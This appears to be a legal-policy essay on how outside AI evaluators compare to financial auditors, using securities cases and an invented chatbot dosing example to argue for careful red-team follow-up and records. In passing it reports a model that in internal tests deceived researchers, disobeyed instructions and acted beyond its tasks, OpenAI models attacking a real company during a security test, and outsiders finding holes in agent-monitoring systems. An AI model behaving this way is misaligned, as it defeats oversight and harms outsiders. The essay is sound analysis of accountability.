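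Personal ties are harder to remove. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably fail the independence test for accountants, who would normally have a conflict if they had lived with or dated the people they audit. The comparison is fair, and a plaintiff's lawyer could quickly explain it to a jury. But such ties are only a reason to suspect that a tester will be lenient, and METR's published reviews of Anthropic have been fairly tough.

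### Access and scope

Outsiders have usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing comes too late and reveals too little. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognize that someone is testing it.

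Embedded testers see more, but how much more varies. Transluce has six weeks with a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that the company uses only internally. It can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier tests. It may ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, also with limited access. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was reporting by December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

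If a company keeps auditors from the evidence they need, they can decline to give an opinion and explain why. Apollo's agreement similarly gives it the right to publish the conditions and limits of its work. A report that reaches no conclusion would be of little use to OpenAI as proof of care, and a plaintiff might ask why the company had restricted access.

The scope of a test matters just as much to a court, and it is easy to overlook when the tester is well known. Transluce is studying whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and will set its own priorities within that run. It has also studied how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. None of this work covers medical advice. If a patient took a dangerous dose of painkillers on a chatbot's advice, these assessments,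 however rigorous, would provide very little evidence of whether the developer had taken reasonable care over that advice.

### Control of the report

The companies have given up some control over publication in the past year. Excerpts published by OpenAI show that its 2025 contracts required testers to submit any publication for its written approval. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI promised editorial independence days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

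The agreements that followed are a compromise. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require redactions. OpenAI can ask for redactions and publication delays.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| What the company may remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but under Apollo's terms not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |
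| What the tester may tell readers | That the company made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affected the conclusions |
| Results on internal-only models | METR reached public conclusions about overall risk | Transluce may not publish any |
| Who has the full version | Anthropic has refused it to a UK parliamentary committee | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's |

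The right to mention redactions has already proved important. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. By contrast, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

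A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full October assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4, and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and pointed out that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would receive it in confidence.

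OpenAI's assessors also face a restriction on what they can publish from interviews. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. McLean would probably have approved of part of this, since he wanted bankers to check what managers told them against written records. But if an employee knows of a failure that nobody wrote down, OpenAI can keep the substance of it out of the report by declining to attest.

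A developer that releases a model before receiving an outsider's approval cannot have relied on that approval in deciding to release it, though the approval may still help to show that the model was safe. METR did not publish its assessment of models that Anthropic had in July 2026 until November 5. METR has also evaluated some models before release, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and those reports would be better evidence about the decision to release them.

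### Closer to an audit or to a comfort letter

In substance, METR's reviews go well beyond negative assurance, and they can include public disagreement with the company, which is rare for an accountant writing a comfort letter. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

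An earlier review was harsher. In May 2026 METR examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and one missing answer had been counted as a "no." METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since, such as METR's own tests of the model.

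A developer could quote METR's review of Anthropic's report very misleadingly. The statement "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would be true, but it would omit METR's finding that Anthropic's report did not establish this. Under Cote's reasoning, that finding is a red flag. Anyone who had read it could no longer rely on Anthropic's report alone, though they might rely on the later evidence.

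Legally, however, even the best of these reviews is closer to a comfort letter, because it lacks three things that support an audit opinion.

Recognized standards are the first. Two accounting firms auditing the same company have to follow the same published standards, and a court can compare their work with those standards, as McLean did with Berardi's. Evaluators testing a medical chatbot have no equivalent rules for how many attacks to try or how to grade the answers. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This should make it easier to compare how independent different testers were, but it would not establish whether they had tested enough.

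Consent is also missing. METR publishes under its own name, but that doesn't mean it agrees to be presented as the authority for a developer's particular claim about a product. An auditor whose consent is required can read the claim and refuse. If the health chatbot's developer wanted to advertise that "independent experts verified our safety testing," when the experts had looked only at its cybersecurity, a consent rule would require the developer to show them that sentence first.

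No equivalent of Section 11 makes an evaluator liable to the people who rely on its report, but ordinary tort law might. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval, and a California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation. The publisher had endorsed the shoes to consumers to encourage sales, for its own profit. A nonprofit that publishes a forty-page assessment full of caveats is in a different position, and an injured user is unlikely to have read it. If the law exposed evaluators to claims from millions of users, they might stop testing or write reports too cautious to be useful.

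Secrecy, by contrast, is a smaller difference between the two professions than it might seem. Auditors also keep their working papers confidential, and investors accept their opinions without seeing the evidence, partly because someone else inspects the auditors. In the United States, this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created within weeks of WorldCom's admission in 2002. When Anthropic redacts METR's evidence, no such body can check METR's work, and Byrne's committee has had to ask as a favor.

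The wording of a report would often tell a deployer how much weight it can bear. Suppose the chain of clinics receives one of these two letters about version 4 of the chatbot:

- "We read the developer's summary of its tests and spoke to its staff. Nothing came to our attention that suggests the results are inaccurate."
- "We drew 3,000 painkiller requests at random from real conversations, ran them on version 4, and graded the answers ourselves. In our opinion the dangerous-dose rate is below 0.2%. The clinics named here may rely on this letter."

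A prudent clinic that had only the first letter would still do some testing of its own, as the hardware chain did. If it had the second, it could reasonably focus its testing on what the letter does not cover, such as the clinic's own instructions to the chatbot and patients who write in Spanish. No rule gives either letter a fixed legal effect, and a jury in a negligence suit would weigh it with the other evidence.

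### Proposals for auditing and assurance levels

Several proposals would make outside testing more like auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines such auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper suggests AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

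Levels of this kind would indicate how much the outsider actually did, which *WorldCom* shows to be important. A deployer could require AAL-2 in its contract, much as a lender requires audited accounts, and a court could then examine the work behind the label. The label can also mislead buyers who take a high level of assurance to mean that the model is safe, because an auditor can be highly confident that a model is dangerous.

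The companies' own proposals concentrate on access. In September, Amodei pledged that each leading developer would give a team of embedded evaluators continuing access similar to employees'. The evaluators would verify that the developer follows its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Anthropic and OpenAI have also signed a White House accord under which companies promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters quotes experts who worry that, without agreed standards and legislation, the companies will dictate how outsiders examine them. Some bills would give outside verification a legal effect, so lawmakers would have to decide who counts as a verifier.

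Testers who have worked inside a company for a year don't have to start from nothing when it announces a release in ten days' time, as testers hired for that release would. The WorldCom banks made a similar claim about their long relationship with WorldCom, but they had trouble showing that they had used it to check anything. An embedded team should therefore keep a dated record of what it examined.

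### The case for insiders

Developers can object that outside testers get too much attention. Their own staff know how they trained the model, can run thousands of tests overnight, and remain available afterwards, so they will probably find more failures than outsiders would. WorldCom offers some support for this, because its internal auditors uncovered the improper transfers in 2002 after Andersen and the banks had missed them.

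Outsiders find different failures from those a company's own testers find. The objection may still be right about numbers, since nobody has shown that outsiders find more. METR's *Updates* record that in early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new vulnerabilities. Both companies have large security and safety teams. METR's page does not show how many vulnerabilities those teams had found, so we can't tell from these exercises who is better at finding them. But a prudent developer could hardly conclude that hiring two outsiders for three weeks would be a waste of money.

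WorldCom also shows that what insiders know does not always protect others. People inside the company knew in March 2001 that line costs would be about half a billion dollars higher than it later reported. The internal audit found the transfers more than a year after the banks had sold the second set of bonds. An outsider would have been useful to investors mainly for being willing to ask for the budget and free to report what was in it, and less for having greater skill.

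A company can also run the tests itself and have outsiders review them. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could become if a malicious user retrained it. The experiments required equipment and expertise that few outsiders have, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outside assessors to review the methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI adopted some of the changes they recommended. It also recorded which ones it had adopted and why it declined the rest, and a developer in court would want that record at least as much as the assessors' names.

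## What a company must do about the failures it finds

Any competent red team will find failures, and a jury will want to know what the company did about them. The securities cases are useful here because banks that investigated properly also found unwelcome facts.

### The backdated contract

*In re Software Toolworks Inc. Securities Litigation* (9th Cir. 1994) involved two underwriters, Montgomery Securities and PaineWebber, that responded well to a problem they discovered. In July 1990, they sold shares in Software Toolworks, which made programs for personal computers and Nintendo consoles, for $18.50 each. In October the company announced large losses, and the share price fell to $2.375.

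Before the sale, the underwriters had found a memo from Hyosung, a Korean manufacturer. According to the memo, Hyosung had backdated a contract so that Toolworks could count $1.7 million of revenue in its 1990 financial year. The auditor, Deloitte, had approved the figure, but the memo was a red flag, so the underwriters could no longer rely on the audit alone.

When the underwriters asked Deloitte to explain, it replied that the two companies had made the agreement in March and had only put it in writing in April. The underwriters then insisted that Deloitte reconfirm in writing the Hyosung contract and Toolworks' similar contracts. They also asked other accounting firms whether Deloitte's method of counting the revenue was right.

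The Ninth Circuit held that this was reasonable as a matter of law, so the underwriters won the issue without a trial. The court added that the investors' argument might have been correct if the underwriters "had done nothing more" after finding the memo. The underwriters won even though Deloitte conceded a genuine dispute about whether the accounts had treated these contracts properly. The court judged how they had responded to the memo and did not require them to prove that the figure was right.

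For some sales in late June, just before the offering, the underwriters did little more than accept Toolworks' assurances that the sales were legitimate. The quarter was usually the slowest for Nintendo games, and Toolworks had sold little in April and had no orders for June as of June 8. It then booked more Nintendo revenue in late June than in the previous two and a half months combined. Many of these were consignment sales, which let shops return whatever they didn't sell, and Toolworks later had to reverse more than $7 million of them. The court sent this issue back for trial because a jury could infer that Toolworks had invented the sales and that the underwriters knew or should have known.

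The June figures were a warning because they were suspiciously good. A developer can get a similar warning from its own tests. If a model's failure rate drops from 8% to zero in the week before release, the developer should find out whether the model improved or the grading changed.

### Changing the grades

Nomura overrode many of the failing grades that outside reviewers gave to mortgages it was buying. The bank paid the reviewers to compare loan files with the lenders' criteria. They gave a 1 to a loan that met the criteria and a 2 to a loan with a defect that was minor or offset by other factors. A 3 meant that the loan failed or that its file lacked documents. Nomura could override a 3 by telling the reviewers to change it to a 2.

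According to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the reviewers graded 501 loans in the larger pools a 3, and Nomura overrode 203 of those grades, or about 40%. Nomura offered no count of its own. Its staff made these decisions from the reviewers' reports, without reading the loan files. When the reviewers asked about a Massachusetts rule that required each loan to benefit the borrower, Nomura's head of checking told them to clear all the Massachusetts loans without looking at each borrower.

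An override can be proper, because a borrower who narrowly misses an income requirement may have large savings, and graders make mistakes. But those mistakes should include grades that are too high as well as too low, and Cote found no evidence that Nomura had ever told a reviewer to lower a grade to a 3. If a developer's managers only turn failures into passes, a plaintiff can argue that they were trying to improve the results rather than correct them.

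Nomura also bought 19 loans from one lender despite their failing grades, then had the grades changed. When RBS, the underwriter, was about to receive the results, Nomura's new head of checking sent the reviewers an email titled "Huge Favor" asking them to mark all 19 as overrides. RBS received the revised reports that day. Nomura produced no other evidence to explain the change.

RBS also overrode its reviewers' findings. For one certificate, the reviewers reported that 33 of 102 loans had failed. A revised report 66 minutes later showed that RBS had overridden 30 of the 33, and it eventually overrode the other three. An RBS employee testified that it might take him 20 minutes to three hours to search a file for reasons to excuse a defect, so 30 files would have taken him at least ten hours.

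The RBS employee responsible did not remember the review, but thought he had probably discussed the recurring problems with the reviewers beforehand. He later re-examined six of the loans and found good reasons to accept them. Cote called it a close question whether a jury could believe that RBS had proper grounds for the overrides, but did not decide it because RBS lost for other reasons. A one-line reason for each loan, written that evening, would have helped RBS much more than an explanation seven years later. In an AI case, a fast review would be weaker evidence of carelessness, because a tester can carefully read 30 short chatbot answers in an hour, but the reasons for each override would still matter.

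RBS was stricter when it was spending its own money. One employee said that if a second appraisal of a house came in more than 20% below the first, he compared the two and rejected the loan if the lower one was right. If the problem was widespread, he said, he recommended more checking, a lower price or no deal. But when another company was selling the loans to investors, a colleague wrote, RBS would "not be as tough." In its samples for two of Nomura's certificates, RBS found 20 appraisals with gaps that large and did nothing about them.

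The standard under Section 11 is what a prudent person would do with their own property, so this double standard was especially awkward for RBS. A developer would also struggle to explain why it sold customers a model that it had barred from its own computers for deleting files without asking.

### Bad results that nobody followed up

Nomura rejected 15.2% of the loans its reviews covered, while the head of its checking staff had described 7–8% as typical for most pools of risky loans. In one pool, it sampled 30% of the loans, rejected nearly two-thirds of that sample, and bought the rest of the pool without checking any more of it. Nomura blamed an unusual problem with documents, which might explain the rejections but not why nobody checked the other 70% for the same problem.

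Cote found no evidence that Nomura had enlarged its sample in any of the 30 large pools that it only sampled, with one possible exception involving a single legal defect in two pools. Nomura asked why it should have checked more loans when its samples were already large. She replied that the problem was Nomura's failure to deal with the samples' alarming results, not their size. The law allowed Nomura to investigate the cause of a high rejection rate and reasonably conclude that the remaining loans were sound, but Nomura had no record of doing so.

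An email exchange from April 2006 suggests why it didn't. Nomura had rejected 90 loans from a lender called People's Choice because of bad appraisals, and the lender's own appraiser had accepted 80 of them. Nomura's head of checking saw an "inherent flaw" in how the lender made loans. A manager on the trading side asked whether they should test more of the values. The head of checking thought it "would not be a bad idea," but warned that the lender might stop selling to Nomura, and asked, "Do we care?" The manager answered, "we care."

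Nomura got another warning that summer from an outside firm it had hired to audit its reviewers. The firm re-examined 109 loans that had passed with a final grade of 1 or 2. It failed seven and found that another 29 lacked critical documents, so about a third of the passing grades were wrong or unsupported. This gave Nomura good reason to doubt its reviewers' grades, although missing documents don't prove that a loan was bad, and most of the audited loans were not in the certificates at issue. Nomura got the results on August 24, 2006, and there is no evidence that it did anything about them. It completed the sale of four of the seven certificates after that date.

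The equivalent for a developer would be to pay an outside laboratory to re-grade a sample of its red-team results, learn that a third of the passes were wrong or unsupported, and release the model relying on the old figures. Although ordering the audit showed some care, the developer would probably be in a worse position in court than if it had never ordered one.

### Five questions about a failure

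These cases suggest five questions that a court could ask about any serious failure a red team finds. No court has yet adopted them for AI.

1. Did someone find out why the model failed?
2. Did the company look for the same failure in other places?
3. Did it repair the cause, or only the examples that the testers had found?
4. Did it test the repair with new attempts?
5. If failures remained, did it restrict or delay the release, or have a good reason not to?

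The company should also record its reasons at each step, including its reasons for doing nothing.

*Software Toolworks* is the best guide to the first two questions, since the underwriters asked for an explanation of one contract and then had the others reconfirmed. Securities law is a weaker guide to repair. A bank that finds bad loans can remove them, or it can correct the prospectus and sell them as bad loans. Cote faulted the banks for failing to make sure that the offering documents were not misleading, which they could have done without improving any of the mortgages. An AI developer usually can't rely on disclosure this way. A warning may protect users who read it, but it doesn't protect a child whose parent didn't read it, or someone outside the conversation who is injured by the model's advice.

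A large red team finds thousands of failures. No company can investigate them all like this, and reasonable care doesn't require it to. Hand's formula would justify much more work on a model recommending a dangerous dose than on one telling a rude joke. A company could sort its failures by severity, ask all five questions about the worst ones and deal with the rest in batches. It would need a sensible method of sorting, and it should check a few of the failures it ranked as minor.

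Fixing a failure can also cause harm. A chatbot that refuses every medical question won't recommend a dangerous dose, but it also won't tell a parent to call an ambulance. The retest should therefore include ordinary requests as well as hostile ones.

The same questions apply to failures discovered after release, when users may already be in danger. The company can switch off a feature, return to an earlier version or withdraw the model while engineers work on the problem.

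### A double dose of syrup

In an invented example, the developer of the health chatbot is preparing to release version 5. Testers pose as parents and ask 400 questions about a children's fever syrup that comes in two strengths, one twice as concentrated as the other. Graders mark 12 answers (3%) as dangerous.

| Step | Careful response | Careless response |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | An engineer and a pharmacist read all 12 answers. In 11, the model assumed that the parent had the weaker syrup. The grader had misread the twelfth, so they change that grade and note why. | In half an hour, the head of product changes nine of the 12 grades to passes because "parents read the label." The reported failure rate falls to 0.75%. |
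| Widen the search | Testers ask 600 questions about 20 other medicines that come in several strengths. Thirty answers (5%), about seven of the medicines, are dangerous. | Nobody tests another medicine. |
| Repair | Engineers make the model ask which strength the parent has before it gives a dose. | Engineers add a filter that recognizes the wording of the three remaining questions. |
| Retest | New testers write 1,000 new questions. Two answers are dangerous, both in Spanish. | Testers repeat the original 400 questions and record no failures, still counting the nine as passes. |
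| Decide on release | The company delays the release by two weeks, switches off dosing advice in Spanish and records why it accepts the remaining risk. | The company releases version 5 on time and records that it has fixed every known failure. |

In July, a mother asks version 5 in English about a cough medicine, and her child receives a double dose. If the company had responded carefully to the failures it found in testing, her lawyer would have to argue that it should have done more, perhaps by never letting a chatbot give doses. She might win, but the company would have a strong case that it had taken reasonable care.

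After the careless response, her lawyer can show the jury the nine answers and ask the head of product to explain each new grade. The reason given, that parents read the label, could be true, but nobody tested it. If the company had watched 50 parents use the chatbot and all of them had checked the bottle, the override might have been justified. The fact that the child took a different medicine doesn't help the company either, because a modest search would probably have revealed that the problem went beyond one syrup.

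### A release that tests stopped

Developers sometimes hold back a model because of its test results. OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was due in October and was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks.

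OpenAI's decision to cancel a major release is good evidence that its tests can stop one, which critics of "accountability theatre" might doubt. The decision would be less useful to OpenAI in a lawsuit about another model, because taking care with one release does not prove that the company took care with another. A plaintiff might even use it against OpenAI. Since the company was able to cancel one release, a jury could ask why it went ahead with a different model that had also done badly in some tests. OpenAI would need to show that it had applied the same standard to both models, or explain why the standard had changed.

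### What the AI lawsuits allege

Several lawsuits accuse AI companies of testing too little or ignoring what they knew. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company's founders knew their technology was dangerous, in part because Google, their former employer, had declined to release their earlier chatbot on safety grounds. The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The court let most of the case continue in May 2025, and the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026.

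In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself alleged that OpenAI squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch ahead of Google. They also alleged that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility, blamed misuse of ChatGPT, and said the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

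In a later suit, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that represents families, accuses OpenAI of negligence in the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. It and other lawyers have brought more than a dozen cases against the company in California, and a court has grouped many of them into one proceeding. The families' cases were still before a San Francisco court at the start of December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

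State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the October suits mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states allege that whistleblowers and internal watchdogs had made the dangers plain, and that OpenAI still rushed out one model after another without enough safety testing. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policy.

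The states' main claim is closer to Section 11 than an ordinary injury suit is, because it concerns what a company said about its product. If the cases go to trial, OpenAI's test results could be important evidence of what the company knew when it made each statement about safety.

A developer that widens its search after finding a dangerous failure also has to make sure that the new tests can't harm outsiders. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI models undergoing a security test attacked a real company in July 2026. Iowa and 14 other states then demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI (1430 KASI, *Iowa, 14 Other States Asking for Transparency, Accountability, From Open AI*, 2026). Iowa's suit includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

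None of these allegations is a finding. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at the start, as in *Garcia*, assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks only whether they would justify a claim. A settlement doesn't establish who was right. The ruling against Nomura is much stronger evidence of what happened there, because it came after both sides had exchanged documents and questioned witnesses. Cote also ruled against the banks even after resolving every factual dispute in their favor. A plaintiff who quotes the AI complaints as proof of how developers test their models is relying on claims that the developers have not yet had a full chance to answer.

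### Foreseeability and punitive damages

A company that has seen a failure in its tests will find it hard to argue later that the failure was unforeseeable. The law generally requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. In the syrup example, the testers saw the model give doses without asking about strength, so a double dose of cough medicine was foreseeable even though they had only asked about fever syrup. A test record can also weaken the argument that the user was to blame. If testers got dangerous advice by presenting their request as fiction, the company can hardly claim that a teenager doing the same was unforeseeable.

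A company can foresee a danger without being negligent. It may have worked hard to reduce the danger and reasonably released the model with a small risk remaining. Every developer releases models with some known failures, and treating each known failure as proof of negligence would come close to strict liability. If a company makes a repair after an injury, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the plaintiff from using that repair to prove negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs.

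Known failures are most dangerous to a company when the plaintiff seeks punitive damages, which punish the defendant in addition to compensating the victim. Section 3294 of California's Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a higher standard than "more likely than not". Malice includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. A corporation normally has to pay punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct or approved it. An executive's signature on a release decision could be evidence of that involvement.

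The classic example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), in which a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge had reduced from the jury's award of $125 million. A car had struck a Ford Pinto from behind, and the fire killed the driver and badly burned a 13-year-old passenger. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture in a rear collision at about 20 miles an hour. Improvements costing about $15 a car would have made the tank safe at much higher speeds, but Ford delayed them to save money.

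In *Grimshaw*, the California court condemned Ford for balancing "human lives and limbs against corporate profits." The ruling conflicts with Hand's formula less than it seems to, because the formula may well require a $15 repair that prevents deadly fires. But a developer should expect jurors to react badly to a memo that compares the cost of a two-week delay with the expected cost of settling with injured children. A better memo would set out the danger, the possible repairs, what each would achieve and why the company chose one of them.

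Knowing about a failure and repairing it badly is usually not enough for punitive damages. In *Software Toolworks*, the Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction for securities fraud, which requires at least recklessness, an extreme departure from ordinary care. Deloitte had departed from its audit plan and obtained only oral confirmation of some contracts. The court thought this showed negligence at most, because Deloitte had done a good deal of real checking. But it let the fraud claim over the late-June sales go to trial against the underwriters, who had seen the warning signs and accepted the company's word.

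In the syrup example, the careful company faces little risk of punitive damages even if its repair proves inadequate. The careless company faces much more risk because its head of product saw 12 dangerous answers, relabeled nine of them without checking anything, and let the company record that it had fixed every known failure. A jury might conclude that he sincerely trusted parents to read the label, which would probably make this negligence. It could also conclude that he knew children might receive double doses and released the model anyway.

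## What the written record must contain and who may see it

In the syrup example, the careful company could explain each decision because its staff had written down their reasons at the time. Nomura had few such notes, and its lawyers tried to supply the missing reasons years later.

### Diligence assembled for the lawsuit

In its brief, Nomura presented its checks on more than 50,000 loans across hundreds of pools as a due diligence program for the seven certificates. Cote called this a "façade" that Nomura had pieced together after the fact. Nomura had done the checks, but it had no evidence that anyone had used them to verify what it told the certificates' buyers.

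Nomura also had no record of why it had put 418 individual loans with a final failing grade into the certificates. Its expert re-examined 17 of them and offered reasons that might have justified passing some. For another 162 loans, Nomura's own checks had contradicted the appraisals. Nomura suggested that the lenders might have sent extra information, but it had no document showing that this had ever happened. One manager testified that he or someone else "would have at some point vetted" the description of the loans with the checking staff.

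Nomura also made its estimate that 1,698 of the unchecked loans might be defective during the lawsuit. Cote ruled it inadmissible because the witness presenting it was not an expert, so the other side could not cross-examine him on whether the estimate's two main assumptions were reasonable. Nomura did not claim that anyone had considered such a calculation when it sold the certificates.

A record reconstructed later can show what a company might have concluded from its files, but the due diligence defense depends on what the company actually concluded before the sale. Whoever writes the reconstruction also knows what went wrong and which answer would help their side.

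The banks argued that their expert had found only a few bad loans. Cote replied that if the descriptions were true, the banks would win because they had told buyers nothing false, but they would still have failed to investigate. A late test is more useful to a developer in a negligence suit. If the developer skipped a test before release, runs it after the injury and finds nothing, it can argue that skipping the test caused no harm, but it can't use the result to show that it was careful before release.

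Notes made at the time are convincing partly because they often embarrass their writers. RBS cited a conference call as part of its diligence on one certificate. Nomura's head of checking, whose group had received two questions on the call, wrote to a colleague, "I took the liberty to bullshit them," which neither bank would have included in a later account of the call.

### A record that an outsider can check

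An outside expert who has never met the testers should be able to work out from the record what they did, check the grades and run the test again. The table shows an invented entry for the careful company's retest of version 5.

| Item | Sample entry | What an expert can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Version 5, build 5.0.3, with system instructions 41 and dosing filter 7 switched on, at customers' settings | Test the same system, or discover that the company released a different one |
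| Threat model | A parent gives a child a double dose because a medicine comes in two strengths. Out of scope: deliberate poisoning | Judge whether this was a sensible danger to test, and see what nobody tested |
| Testers and time | Four contractors and a pharmacist, new to the project, who knew about the repair. June 9–12, 96 hours in total | Assess their skill, effort and independence |
| Attempts | 1,000 questions, 940 in English and 60 in Spanish. Eighteen timed out and the testers sent them again. The log holds all 1,018 attempts | Recalculate the failure rate |
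| Grading rule | "Dangerous" means a dose above the label's limit, or any dose given before the parent states the strength. Two people grade each answer separately | Re-grade a sample |
| Result | Two dangerous answers, both in Spanish: 0.2% of all questions, 3.3% of those in Spanish | See whether the average hides a weak spot |
| Overrides | One. The pharmacist changed answer 611 from dangerous to safe because that medicine comes in only one strength. The log keeps both grades | Check the reason against the label |
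| Repair | June 15: engineers switch off dosing advice in Spanish | Compare the repair with its cause |
| Retest | June 16: 200 new questions in Spanish, and no answer gives a dose. In 200 ordinary questions in English, the model's answers are as useful as before | See whether the repair worked and what it cost |
| Release decision | June 18: the head of product approves release on June 26, two weeks late, because no English answer was dangerous. The pharmacist objects that every dose should come with a picture of the label | See who knew what, and how the company dealt with the objection |

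A plaintiff's lawyer would look first for the pharmacist's objection. The company should record it anyway, because the pharmacist may testify, and if the objection were missing from the file, it would then look as if someone had removed it.

Companies can easily lose the records of failed attacks, since nobody needs them to fix the model. Without those records, an expert can't tell whether two dangerous answers came from 1,000 questions or from 20. Companies also retire old models, and an expert can't rerun a test on a model that no longer exists. A developer should keep a working copy of the tested system for as long as someone could sue over it.

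The entry lists the model, the instructions and the filter because a change to any of them can alter the answers. The law firm DLA Piper sells "legal red teaming," in which lawyers try to make a model produce answers that could create legal liability. Its *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) reports that technical teams often say a change has not affected a model's safeguards, and that tests then show otherwise.

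If a model grades the answers, the record must also identify which version of that model was used. *Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes how the firm's lawyers score answers from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (critical risk) and record a reason for each score. They train a grading model on those scores, use it on thousands of further answers, and compare a sample of its grades with their own judgment. A record of how often the lawyers and the model agreed would let an expert estimate how many dangerous answers the model missed.

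### Getting the record into evidence

Federal courts follow the Federal Rules of Evidence, and most states have similar rules. These rules matter even before trial, because a judge deciding whether a case should go to a jury considers only evidence that would be admissible at trial.

A written record is hearsay if someone offers it to prove that its contents are true. This rule restricts the developer more than the plaintiff. A court will normally admit the March 3 page as the company's own statement if the plaintiff offers it to prove that version 4 gave five dangerous answers, but the company needs an exception to the hearsay rule to use the same page as proof that the other 495 answers were safe.

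The usual hearsay exception is Rule 803(6), for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the events it describes. The company must have kept it in the course of a regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A qualified witness has to confirm all this, in person or in a written certificate. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the way the company prepared it makes it untrustworthy.

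In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a train engineer gave his employer a statement two days after a crossing accident and died before the trial. The US Supreme Court held that the railroad could not use the statement as a business record, because the main use of such reports was "in litigating, not in railroading." A log that testers complete for every release would probably qualify as a business record under Rule 803(6), but a summary that the company wrote after the injury probably would not. Many courts don't treat a computer's automatic output as hearsay, since no person made a statement, but the company still has to show that its logging system works.

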